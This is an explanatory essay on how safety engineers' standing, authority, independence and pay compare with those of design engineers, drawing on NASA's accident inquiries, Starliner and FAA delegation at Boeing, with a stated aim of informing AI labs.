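# The standing of safety engineers and design engineers in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and what AI labs can learn from it

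## Who are safety engineers, and why are they often seen as a cost?

Companies that build aircraft, run nuclear reactors or operate large computer systems employ two broad kinds of engineer. Some create the product and keep it working, while others, the safety engineers, look for ways it could kill people, poison land or let in an intruder, and try to prevent them. The two groups often hold similar degrees and work in the same buildings, but they can differ greatly in standing, meaning the respect, influence, pay and career prospects that a job carries inside an organisation. At some companies and in some decades, safety engineers have been an elite, while elsewhere managers have treated them as an overhead and cut them first when money ran short.

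The difference matters because a warning only helps if someone with power acts on it, and people with power tend to listen to colleagues they respect. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now employ safety staff and must decide how much influence to give them.

### Four kinds of engineer

Design engineers create the product or system, and managers judge their work mainly on whether it performs and ships. In nuclear power, their work includes designing reactor cores and the instruments for them, according to *Nuclear Engineers*, part of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to occupations. For example, design engineers decide how many fuel rods a core holds and how far apart the rods stand.

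Safety engineers find and reduce the ways a system could cause serious harm. They routinely check that the plans for a new machine meet safety requirements, a task listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Health and Safety Engineers*. They also investigate accidents and direct the installation of safety devices. A safety engineer reviewing a designer's reactor core would ask what happens to it if the cooling pumps stop.

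Quality-assurance engineers check that a product meets its specification. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them separately in software. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes how they write test plans for new programs, run the tests and report defects to the developers. Their work overlaps with safety engineering, but safety engineers ask whether the specification itself is safe. For example, a valve passes its quality test if it closes within two seconds of a command, as its specification requires, but two seconds may be too slow to prevent an explosion.

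Security engineers protect computer systems against deliberate attack. For example, one might check whether a person with a stolen password could reach the computers that run a power plant and, if so, block the route. Unlike a part that wears out, an attacker looks for the weakest point and tries another when that one is closed.

In practice, the two jobs overlap. The Bureau lists monitoring plants for compliance with regulations among the duties of nuclear engineers, alongside designing reactor cores, and software developers test their own programs. Every competent designer thinks about safety, but the jobs differ in what each person is responsible for. Finding hazards is the safety engineer's job, whereas a hazard found late is a setback for the designer.

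### Standing, authority, independence and pay

Discussions of safety staff often fail to distinguish four things that can vary separately. Standing is the broadest of the four and the hardest to measure. Signs of it include whether designers consult a safety engineer early or send over the finished drawings, and whether a move into the safety group counts as a promotion.

Formal authority is the power that written rules give a job. Its strongest form is sign-off authority, the power to approve or block a design, release or operation. In the United States, experienced engineers can obtain a Professional Engineering licence from a state, which allows them to sign off on projects and oversee other engineers' work. Entry-level jobs do not require the licence, so two engineers in the same office may differ in what they can approve.

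Independence is the degree to which a checker's pay, promotion, budget and superiors come from outside the project under review. Pay is one part of standing, and people often use it to measure the whole because it is the easiest part to count.

A hypothetical reviewer at an aircraft company has formal authority because a wing design needs her signature before production. If the manager of the wing programme also writes her annual appraisal, she has very little independence and may hesitate to use that authority. She might earn more than the designers and still be the last to hear about design changes. A veto, a raise and a new boss would each fix a different problem.

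Sociologists have measured how the general public ranks occupations, which is roughly related to standing. *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) reports a study in which 1,001 American adults placed job titles on a ladder from 1 to 9. Aeronautical engineers averaged 6.9, above airline pilots at 6.6 and bankers at 6.1. Several occupations that consist of checking other people's work scored lower, including bank examiner at 5.3 and budget examiner at 4.9. But air traffic controllers, whose main purpose is to keep aircraft from colliding, scored 6.2, so the public does not rate a job low merely because it is about safety. Only about 80 people rated each of these titles except banker, and the public's opinion of an occupation may have little to do with how colleagues treat the people in it.

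*Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes* (Hout, Smith and Marsden, 2015) compares the same survey's ratings with the share of people in each occupation who had attended college and the share who earned at least $45,000 a year. Education and pay carried about equal weight. Salary is therefore evidence of standing, but much of an occupation's standing depends on other things. Christ, Fleming and colleagues mention firefighters and schoolteachers as people who may have a higher social status than their income suggests.

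### What the pay figures can show

Even with that caution, the official US median wages are useful. Half the people in an occupation earn more than its median wage. The 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Force, mass, mechanisms, and vectors* (2026). The 2025 figures come from the Bureau's occupational profiles, including *Information Security Analysts*, the nearest official category to security engineers.

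| Occupation | Median pay, 2024 | Median pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace engineers | $134,830 | $134,960 |
| Nuclear engineers | $127,520 | $133,970 |
| Health and safety engineers | $109,660 | $115,160 |
| Information security analysts | – | $129,180 |
| Software developers, QA analysts and testers together | – | $134,040 |
| Software developers alone | – | $135,980 |
| QA analysts and testers alone | – | $104,300 |

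In 2025 the typical health and safety engineer earned more than the median for all US engineers ($108,620) and for mechanical engineers ($104,110), but about 15% less than the typical aerospace engineer. The gap with aerospace engineers had been 19% a year earlier, but it doesn't by itself show that engineers are paid less for working in safety.

The larger weakness is that the categories don't cleanly separate safety engineers from design engineers. "Health and safety engineers" covers workplace safety as well as product safety, and includes people who study fire hazards in buildings. Manufacturing employs 23% of them and construction 9%. A specialist in reactor accidents may well appear in the row for nuclear engineers, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people who examine nuclear accidents or specialise in safety regulations in that occupation. No category isolates aircraft safety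 or reactor safety. Comparing the first three rows therefore compares industries at least as much as it compares design engineers with safety engineers.

The pay ranges also overlap heavily. In 2025 the middle half of health and safety engineers earned between $90,930 and $142,980, according to *National Wages 17-2111.00* on O*NET OnLine, the US government's occupational database. The middle half of aerospace engineers earned between $106,110 and $169,690, according to the corresponding page, *National Wages 17-2011.00*. More than a quarter of health and safety engineers earned more than the median aerospace engineer.

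Software allows a somewhat cleaner comparison, because developers and testers work on the same programs. The combined median of $134,040 mostly reflects developers, who make up nine in ten people in the group. Testers earned 23% less than developers. The gap was 39% at software publishers, where developers earned $164,550 and testers $101,070, but only 5% in manufacturing, where the figures were $136,330 and $129,930. Manufacturers may give testers harder work, because a software fault in a machine can injure someone, or the two sectors may hire people with different experience. The medians aren't enough to tell which. Information security analysts, who check software for weaknesses that attackers could use, earned 5% less than developers and so much more than testers, who check it for ordinary defects.

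The figures show that safety and security people are not always badly paid. They don't show that employers pay less for a job because it involves checking other people's work, or how much influence the people in these jobs have.

### Why prevention looks like waste

Safety engineers are often seen as a cost partly because of how companies keep their books. Accountants call a department a profit centre if it brings in its own revenue, and a cost centre if they record only its spending. A safety department is almost always a cost centre, because customers don't pay separately for the accidents it prevents. The label is accurate and neutral as a bookkeeping term, and design departments are often cost centres too. But a design department can point to the aircraft it designed and the orders that followed, while a safety department's best result is that no accident happens. An executive looking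 for savings can see what the safety department spends on salaries, but not the accidents it prevented. Security teams have the same problem.

The costs of safety work are easier to see than its benefits. When a safety engineer asks for another month of testing, the company knows how long the delay will last, what it will cost and who asked for it, and the customer complains immediately. If the testing prevents a crash six years later, nobody will know which crash it prevented.

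*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) traces how this imbalance grows inside companies, using more than a dozen case studies in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals, oil and cars. A manager who is behind on output can tell people to work longer hours or give them time to repair the underlying process. Longer hours produce results the same day, while repairs take months for simple processes and several years for something as complex as product development. So the manager chooses longer hours, and when people can't work any longer, takes time away from maintenance and improvement.

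Skipping maintenance appears to work at first. Equipment does not break down the week after a missed inspection, and Repenning and Sterman describe a "grace period" in which the company gets both higher output and lower maintenance bills. The damage comes later, when output falls and the shortfall creates pressure to skip still more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman studied productivity, not safety, so applying their account to safety is an inference. If anything, the cycle should be harder to escape in safety, because a neglected machine starts to turn out bad parts within months, while a neglected hazard may go unnoticed for decades.

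Who controls the budget also matters. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Architectural and Engineering Managers*, engineering managers prepare budgets for projects, staff and equipment, draw up production schedules, and hire and supervise staff. They may also direct quality assurance and testing, and the Bureau notes that they are often under pressure to meet deadlines and budgets. When one manager has all these duties, the person whom a safety finding would embarrass also decides how many people look for such findings. Even a well-meaning manager has to weigh every request for more testing against something the project visibly needs, and will hear about a missed deadline before a problem that testing would have caught.

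Success makes safety spending harder to justify. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe a cycle that begins with a high accident rate. Managers and regulators respond with close oversight, and accidents fall until people stop believing that one could happen. The oversight then seems needlessly expensive, and budget pressure leads to cuts in training, certification and inspections. Accidents do not return at once, so the cuts seem harmless. NASA's managers believed this when they reduced safety work on the space shuttle, which they had come to regard as routine. When an accident does happen, few people connect it with a budget decision made years earlier.

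Marais and Leveson offer this as a pattern for investigators to look for, and they illustrate it with known accidents instead of testing it on a sample of organisations. Companies that cut their safety staff and had no accident do not become case studies, so we cannot learn from the accident literature how often the cycle ends in an accident.

### A worked example

A company can learn little from its own good record, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $5 billion, and a safety unit that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance. The unit would cut the average yearly loss from $50 million (1% of $5 billion) to $25 million. That saves $5 million a year more than the unit costs, so a company that could see these probabilities would keep it.

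Nobody at the plant can see them. They see accidents or the lack of them. If the yearly chance of an accident is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten years that gives:

- without the unit, 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%
- with the unit, 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%

A decade without an accident is therefore likely whether or not the unit works. Someone who began with even odds that it works should, after such a decade, put the chance at about 51%. Reaching 95% confidence on this kind of evidence would take nearly 600 accident-free years.

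An executive who abolishes the unit saves the company $200 million over the decade, and the saving appears in the accounts every year. The chance of at least one accident in that time roughly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.6%, but there is still about a 90% chance that nothing happens and the decision looks shrewd. If the executive moves on after five years, the chance of leaving before any accident is 95%. An executive who keeps the unit is in a worse position, because there is still a 5% chance of an accident during the decade, after which people will ask what the spending achieved.

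Annual budgets also have no line for the $25 million saving, because it is an average over many years. The unit makes no difference in 199 years out of 200 and saves $5 billion in the remaining one.

Over ten years, 100 such plants would have about ten accidents without safety units and about five with them. A regulator or an industry association has some chance of noticing that difference, but a single company has to rely on analysis or on the experience of others.

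The calculation also assumes that the company would pay for the whole accident. If insurers, neighbours or taxpayers paid $2 billion of the $5 billion, the unit would save the company only $15 million a year, less than it costs. Cutting the unit would then be rational for shareholders but bad for society as a whole.

### When the spending really is waste

The same arithmetic shows why bad safety programmes are hard to detect. If the unit still cost $20 million a year but lowered the yearly chance of an accident only from 1% to 0.7%, it would save an average of $15 million a year and lose money. It would have a 93% chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 95% for the effective unit, so no one could tell the two apart from the accident record. A useless department could defend itself almost as well by saying "we have had no accidents", so it is not reckless for an executive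 to ask a safety department for better evidence of its value.

Some safety measures achieve nothing, and some do harm. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a relief valve to prevent a build-up of pressure and a backup valve for the operator to open if the first one stuck. When the first valve did stick, the indicator lights still came on as if it had opened, because the circuit detected only whether power had reached the valve. The operator therefore didn't open the backup, and there was an explosion. The second valve had cost money, made the system more complicated, and made the engineers so confident that they saw no need to examine the wiring.

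Paperwork can fail in a similar way. After a run of equipment breakdowns, a plant may write longer maintenance procedures and check more closely that people follow them. This can reduce errors in a particular task, but it can also convince skilled mechanics that management doesn't trust them, so some leave and others follow the written steps even when they are wrong. Designers who have sat through reviews of this sort have reason to think that safety staff slow the work without improving the product, and reviewers who do find problems then get the same reputation.

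A lack of accidents proves little, so a company that wants to tell useful safety work from waste has to look at what happens before accidents: the hazards that reviewers found, the design changes that followed, and the near misses that staff reported. Marais and Leveson recommend monitoring risk continuously and basing the level of oversight on that risk rather than on the latest accident figures. This is sensible, but such measures are easily distorted. Some companies reward the workers who report the fewest incidents, which discourages reporting. When the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the promise, reports fell to about a sixth, which a manager who knew only the totals would have mistaken for an improvement in safety.

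## Why did NASA's safety engineers lose their standing, and did reform restore it?

NASA reorganised its safety work after each of three fatal accidents: the Apollo 1 fire in 1967 and the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Outside investigators examined the standing of its safety engineers as well as the failed hardware, so few organisations have a better documented history on this subject. But inquiries follow accidents, so the record rarely covers the years when safety staff did their job well.

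### From the Apollo fire to Challenger

In NASA's early years, safety was part of ordinary engineering and hardly existed as a separate career. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), contractors and NASA engineers handled it together, and a small reliability office had disappeared from NASA's organisation charts by 1963. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* nevertheless describes a careful engineering culture, in which engineers regarded failure as a normal part of space flight, debated risks vigorously and made "what if" questions central to design reviews.

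In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in a capsule on the ground. Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and told NASA to open safety offices at its headquarters and each of its centres for human space flight. NASA also hired Jerome Lederer, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, to create a system safety programme. System safety is the study of how the parts of a system, including its software and operators, can combine to cause an accident, and it starts while the design is still on paper.

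The new offices had a weakness from the start because their funding was tied to the programmes they oversaw. Howard McCurdy, a scholar of NASA's culture cited by Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, says many of the agency's employees also resented the outside oversight. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld leave open whether NASA's engineers ever fully accepted Lederer's programme, so the safety engineers may never have had all the standing they later seemed to lose.

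Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. The night before, NASA managers had discussed the launch by teleconference with engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, but no system safety engineer took part. The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, titled a chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". It recommended a safety chief who would report directly to the NASA administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency and lead a workforce independent of the programmes.

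NASA created the post within months, but the new chief did not get direct authority, and safety staff at the centres still depended on programmes for funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits government agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. The office recommended central funding and suggested that most of NASA's safety managers believed this would secure their independence. NASA had still not made the change when it lost the shuttle Columbia 13 years later.

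### The case for cutting back

By the mid-1990s, some people at NASA thought the agency had overreacted to Challenger and that layers of inspection had made safety work bloated and expensive. In 1995, reviewers led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, concluded that the shuttle was about as safe as current technology could make it and recommended that NASA reduce its safety, reliability and quality-assurance work. They also dismissed the people who raised concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy", according to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld.

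This accusation of conspiracy was difficult to answer. To anyone who believed it, the harder a safety engineer argued against cuts, the more she seemed to be protecting her own job. One phrase in one review can't show what engineers across NASA thought, but the agency later reduced its safety work.

The cuts did not look reckless at the time. The shuttle had flown without a fatal accident since its return to service in 1988, and some of the inspections may well have achieved little. In 1996 NASA began to hand responsibility for shuttle operations to a single contractor. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress had set up to oversee safety, reviewed the plan and found that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks.

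Under the new contract, NASA moved from "oversight" to "insight". Its staff had previously inspected much of the work, but now they relied mostly on reviews and performance measures. The agency dropped tens of thousands of mandatory inspection points and lost many of the people with the experience to question a contractor's analysis. Over about a decade, the shuttle programme's budget fell by 40% in purchasing power. In 1999, a team that NASA had appointed after several close calls warned that the programme was using past success to justify greater risk, and found that the safety organisation wasn't independent enough.

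### What the Columbia investigators found

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The team then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that could have revealed the danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said this reversed the burden of proof, since managers of a hazardous operation should demand evidence that it is safe.

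Some members of the team told the board they feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they raised contrary views. Safety staff could have raised those views for them. They were present during the team's work, in the room where engineers evaluated problems, and on the committee that managed the mission, but they were largely silent.

The board wrote that "careers in safety have lost organizational prestige" in a single sentence about the effects of job cuts and outsourcing. In the same sentence, it reported that NASA had eliminated safety posts and that the shuttle programme now decided for itself how much oversight it needed. The remark about prestige carries some weight because the investigators spent seven months on the case, but they did not measure standing and gave no figures for pay, promotions or transfers to support it.

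The board documented the structural problems in much more detail. The manager responsible for overall shuttle safety had a one-person safety staff. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at critical points in the safety process. He ran headquarters' safety review before each launch, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

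### How the safety engineers lost influence

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld trace part of the problem to NASA putting its system safety engineers in quality assurance, which is often one of the less prestigious groups in engineering. This separated them from the design engineers and limited their influence on the design. Safety engineers have to question the specification itself, so they need to be present when the designers write it.

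Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld add that colleagues often stigmatise or ignore system safety engineers, and sometimes ostracise them. This claim is based partly on their own experience at NASA and on conversations with current and former system safety engineers there. Those engineers knew the working atmosphere better than any outsider, but they also had a stake in how their treatment was described, and the paper gives no comparable account from the design engineers.

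Dependence on project funding further weakened the safety engineers. Projects "purchased" safety work from the safety office at their NASA centre, and each project manager decided how much to buy. The manager could also choose and adapt the safety standards for the project, because NASA treated its standards more like guidelines. If a manager bought 2,000 hours of safety analysis and the analysts found a fault that delayed the launch, the manager could buy only 1,000 hours the next year, and the safety office would have to find other work for its staff. The analysts would be aware of this risk even if nobody threatened them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the experts who were supposed to oversee the programmes depended on them for their livelihoods.

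Tight budgets left few analysts, and at times one system safety engineer supported an entire NASA centre. A safety representative at a meeting could accept the project's analysis or dispute it in front of people who almost always had more data and staff. Even conscientious safety engineers could therefore be expected to stay silent. Their silence probably damaged their standing further, because a designer who has never heard a useful objection from the safety office has little reason to consult it.

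The history of one review panel shows how the programme's managers gradually took control of a check on their own work. NASA set up the Senior Safety Review Panel in 1981 to examine new hazards and the reasons for declaring old ones resolved. Its chair and members came from the shuttle's safety organisations. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe what followed:

- The shuttle programme asked to send some people as advisers.
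- After a few years, the programme's representatives became members, and later they began to take leading roles.
- By 2000, responsibility for the panel had moved from the safety office to the shuttle programme office. The programme's representatives outnumbered the safety engineers, and one of them was chair, against NASA's own rules.
- Someone proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes. An uproar stopped the plan.

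The programme also limited the panel to reviewing "out-of-family" events, meaning those outside previous experience. Foam had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank for about 20 years, and NASA classed it as "in-family", so the panel no longer reviewed it. No single step abolished the independent review, and each could be seen as improving cooperation.

### Independent of the project, but close to the engineers

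Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld propose three principles for organising system safety:

1. It needs a direct link to decision-makers and influence over their decisions, which includes prestige.
2. It needs independence from project management, but not from engineering.
3. It needs direct channels of communication to most parts of the organisation.

The second principle treats project managers and design engineers differently. A project manager is responsible for cost and schedule, so a safety engineer who depends on that manager has a conflict of interest. But a safety engineer benefits from working closely with the design engineers, because they know how the system works and what they are about to change. Suppose a designer runs a main hydraulic line and its backup through the same compartment, where one fire could destroy both. A safety engineer at the next desk can object while the lines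 exist only on a drawing. An auditor in a separate building may not notice until the final review, when moving a line would take months and the project manager would have a strong reason to resist.

NASA's safety staff needed independent funding and close contact with designers, but before the Columbia accident they had neither. The safety organisations relied on the shuttle programme for money, and system safety was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect designs. Critics had pressed NASA since 1986 to make its safety staff more independent, but independence alone could have left them just as far from the designers.

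The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA give an independent group of engineers control of the shuttle's technical requirements and of all waivers, which are formal permissions to depart from a requirement. The group would get its funding directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

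The waivers show why this power mattered. The shuttle had 4,222 items listed in the most critical category, meaning that a failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

The board took the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme as one of its models, because the engineers who control technical requirements there are also responsible for safety. Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. Of the corporation's 2,200 technical staff, 29% had doctorates and 41% had master's degrees. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, against 14.6% for commercial ones, and gave the independent checks much of the credit. However, the figures came from a briefing at one of the corporation's own forums, and the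 comparison doesn't adjust for differences in rockets, payloads or budgets.

### The Independent Technical Authority and its simulation

NASA responded by creating the Independent Technical Authority. It gave senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, control over technical requirements, with budgets and a chain of command outside the programmes. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", who worked for them while keeping their ordinary project jobs. Some Boeing engineers have a similar double role when they approve designs for the aviation regulator.

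*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes a computer model of the scheme, built to help NASA assess it. A system dynamics model uses equations to track how quantities such as staff numbers, schedule pressure and risk affect one another over time. This model's nine linked parts covered topics such as launch rates, the ageing of the shuttles and the skills of the safety staff. The team based the model on Leveson's long association with NASA, interviews with current and former employees, accident reports, books and press articles.

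The team ran the model 200 times, each time randomly varying the inputs that described the new authority by up to 30% above or below their starting estimates. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority's success lasted and risk stayed low for a long period. In the rest, the authority gained influence at first and then collapsed.

Even in the successful runs, the authority quickly became as effective as it could be, then declined and settled at a lower level. Once accidents became rare, managers began to regard safety as a solved problem and moved money to more urgent work, and the quality of safety analysis slipped.

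The collapses usually began with too few staff or too little money or support. When accidents became frequent, managers gave safety more resources, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to do much to reduce risk. Their staff fell behind on investigations and issued large numbers of waivers so that the shuttles could keep flying.

Prestige helps explain why similar starting points could lead to such different results. A respected authority attracts strong engineers, who produce and demand better analysis. Its decisions are then sound more often, project teams come to trust it, and it can more easily fill the next vacancy with someone good. This process can also run in reverse. After a few weak appointments, the analysis gets worse, the authority loses arguments it should have won, and ambitious engineers look for jobs elsewhere.

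Hiring a few eminent warrant holders would not have been enough to sustain the loop. In the model, the authority's performance depended heavily on safety analyses from ordinary safety staff at NASA and its contractors, most of whom worked outside the authority. The trusted agents were also a weak point, because they still faced the schedule and budget pressures that the warrant holders were protected from.

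These results come from a model, not from observations of NASA. The 75% is the share of runs that succeeded under one team's assumptions, not a forecast of the real scheme's chance of success, and different starting estimates would have given a different share. The modellers had already concluded that weak and dependent safety staff contributed to the Columbia accident, and the technical authority programme funded part of their work. The time scale is also hard to relate to real events. In the successful run described in detail, a serious incident or accident came at about month 850, some 71 years in, whereas the real shuttles retired in 2011, six years after the paper appeared.

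### Recruitment as an early warning

The paper's practical suggestion doesn't depend on the 75% figure. Dulac and colleagues looked for signs that would show a safety organisation was weakening before an accident did. In their model, the number of incidents under investigation gave an earlier signal than the number of waivers, which rose sharply only when risk was already climbing fast. The incident count can mislead, though, because it stays low if staff stop reporting problems.

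One proposed measure of the authority's standing was whether it could keep recruiting the "best of the best". Employees know which assignments their colleagues consider prestigious, and strong engineers have other options, so applications should fall soon after an office loses influence. An organisation could track the quality of its safety staff, how many leave and how many people apply for each vacancy.

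The idea is plausible and cheap to try, and it gives managers something to measure other than the absence of accidents. But according to the paper, the indicators still needed testing on the real system, and they could also be misleading. Managers can order good engineers into safety posts for a year, which improves the figures without making the job more attractive. High pay might draw strong applicants to an office that designers ignore. Recruitment data would be most useful alongside evidence of influence, such as how often a safety review changes a design.

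### What NASA built instead

After Columbia, NASA also created the Engineering and Safety Center to assess projects' engineering from outside. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld objected that the Center had no procedures for reviewing system safety in every programme and didn't include system safety engineering among its fields. They were writing soon after it opened, so their criticism applies to its original design, not its later work.

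NASA soon replaced the warrant holders with a broader system of technical authorities. These are senior specialists in engineering, safety, and health and medicine who work alongside a programme but answer to a separate chain of command. They can take a disagreement with a programme manager as high as the NASA administrator. The system gave them formal authority and more independence than the shuttle's safety staff had in 2003, but it could not guarantee that programme managers would respect their advice.

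### The Starliner dispute

The best recent evidence comes from Boeing's Starliner, a capsule that carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA and Boeing then argued for weeks over whether the astronauts should return in the same capsule.

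At the time, NASA described a healthy debate. Its safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he was focused on "combating organizational silence", according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*. Officials said the August decision to bring the capsule back empty was unanimous. Steve Stich, the commercial crew programme manager, said he would not call the discussions "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

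Stich's account is hard to reconcile with an independent team's report that NASA released in February 2026, although he may have had particular meetings in mind. The investigators drew on 66 interviews about how NASA and Boeing had made decisions, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. One interviewee recalled yelling in meetings, and another said it was probably the ugliest environment they had ever worked in.

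Roberto (2026) quotes the investigators' findings in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*. The technical authorities, along with NASA's space station and flight operations staff, felt that others "undervalued or ignored" their input. Many people thought the leaders of the crew programme and Boeing had made up their minds before hearing all the views. The investigators concluded that this perception had created organisational silence, the problem DeLoach had said he was trying to prevent. One interviewee said colleagues asked why they should bother to object when the person in charge was already driving in one direction.

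The burden of proof had also shifted again. According to The Space Review, some participants felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Debris Assessment Team had faced the same demand to show that the shuttle was unsafe 21 years earlier.

In 2003, the engineers who asked for pictures never got them. With Starliner, NASA did get further analysis before the final decision on the crew, though the investigators wrote that this took a "governance intervention". NASA then sent Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. During Starliner's descent, a thruster on the crew module failed. If the one remaining thruster for that direction of movement had also failed, anyone on board would have died.

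Part of the explanation is probably that the reforms gave technical authorities enough formal power to win an argument even when programme leaders didn't respect them. But NASA also had a second spacecraft available in 2024, so caution was much easier than it had been for Columbia, which had no ready substitute. The interviews are good evidence that the technical authorities had low standing with Starliner's leaders, though people who have been through a bitter dispute may remember it differently from those who ran the meetings. Starliner is also only one programme, so the interviews can't show whether the same was true across NASA.

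### Access to data, and people to use it

Safety engineers need data as well as standing, because the power to withhold approval is of little use without the relevant information. Under the commercial crew contracts, Boeing owned Starliner, and NASA bought flights as a service. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said this hands-off approach had left the agency without the knowledge of the system it needed to certify the spacecraft with confidence. NASA's inspector general similarly found in *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience, and had not used its limited contractual rights to obtain data from flight simulator training.

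Dulac and colleagues had explored a similar danger in the shuttle programme. In their model, handing more work to contractors made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee the contractors and combine their work safely, after which risk rose steeply. Starliner suggests that this warning deserved attention, though it doesn't confirm the model.

Unclear rules about who was in charge made the dispute worse. NASA did not declare the thruster failures a mishap while the capsule was in orbit, and the inspector general found that the agency took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said an early declaration would have made it much clearer who had authority to decide on the crew's return.

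According to NASA, the panel's report on 2025 listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists the panel's four conditions for technical authority to work: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources and sustained commitment from leaders. The Rogers Commission asked for much the same independence and staffing in 1986.

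Recruiting and keeping good people may now be the hardest part of reform. Budget cuts were set to reduce NASA's staff to its smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, and the panel warned that the agency was losing the technical oversight it needed. Isaacman plans to convert some contractor jobs into civil service posts to rebuild NASA's own expertise. This could give the technical authorities more colleagues who can check a contractor's work, if experienced engineers want the jobs.

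## Does the power to approve a design raise an engineer's standing at an aircraft maker?

US aircraft makers employ engineers who approve the company's own work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's technical authorities have a separate chain of command, but these engineers are paid by the company whose work they judge. They have considerable formal authority, because the company can't sell an airliner until someone acting for the FAA has found that it meets the rules. It is less clear whether that authority earns them respect or helps their careers.

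Most of the evidence comes from Boeing, because two crashes of its 737 MAX led to several inquiries into how its approvers worked. The main inquiries did not cover approvers at other manufacturers, who may fare better or worse.

### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An airliner needs several approvals. A type certificate covers the design, and a production certificate allows the company to build aircraft to that design. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

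For each safety rule, the company has to show that its design complies, and the FAA has to find that it does. Suppose a rule requires a wing to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Design engineers calculate the stresses, plan a test and bend a wing until it carries that load. Someone acting for the FAA checks the method, watches the test and decides whether the evidence satisfies the rule.

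The person who approves a design on the FAA's behalf usually works for the manufacturer. Congress first allowed such delegation in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a 2024 report by a panel that Congress ordered. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the FAA delegates because its staff is limited, aircraft have become more complex, and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Regulators in other countries delegate work too. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

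From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in some 90 million flights. Supporters of delegation could cite that record, but pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to it, so we can't tell from it how well delegation worked. The House committee thought the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### Who chooses the approver

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, known as designated engineering representatives. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. The company now holds the delegation and runs a unit of approvers, called unit members. The FAA let experienced companies such as Boeing choose these people with little agency involvement.

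The two systems differed in several ways before Congress changed the law in 2020:

| | FAA-appointed engineer | Company-appointed approver |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the appointment | The FAA | The company |
| Who paid the engineer | An employer or clients | The company |
| Whose designs the engineer could approve | An employer's, or any client's if independent | The company's |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular, with an assigned official | Mostly through company managers and advisers |

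The FAA's reason for the last change was that its technical experts were receiving many enquiries from Boeing's approvers, which a layer of company advisers could sort first. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that Boeing's internal procedures hindered approvers from talking to the agency directly. Approvers could contact it only with technical questions about how to show compliance, so they could not raise concerns freely.

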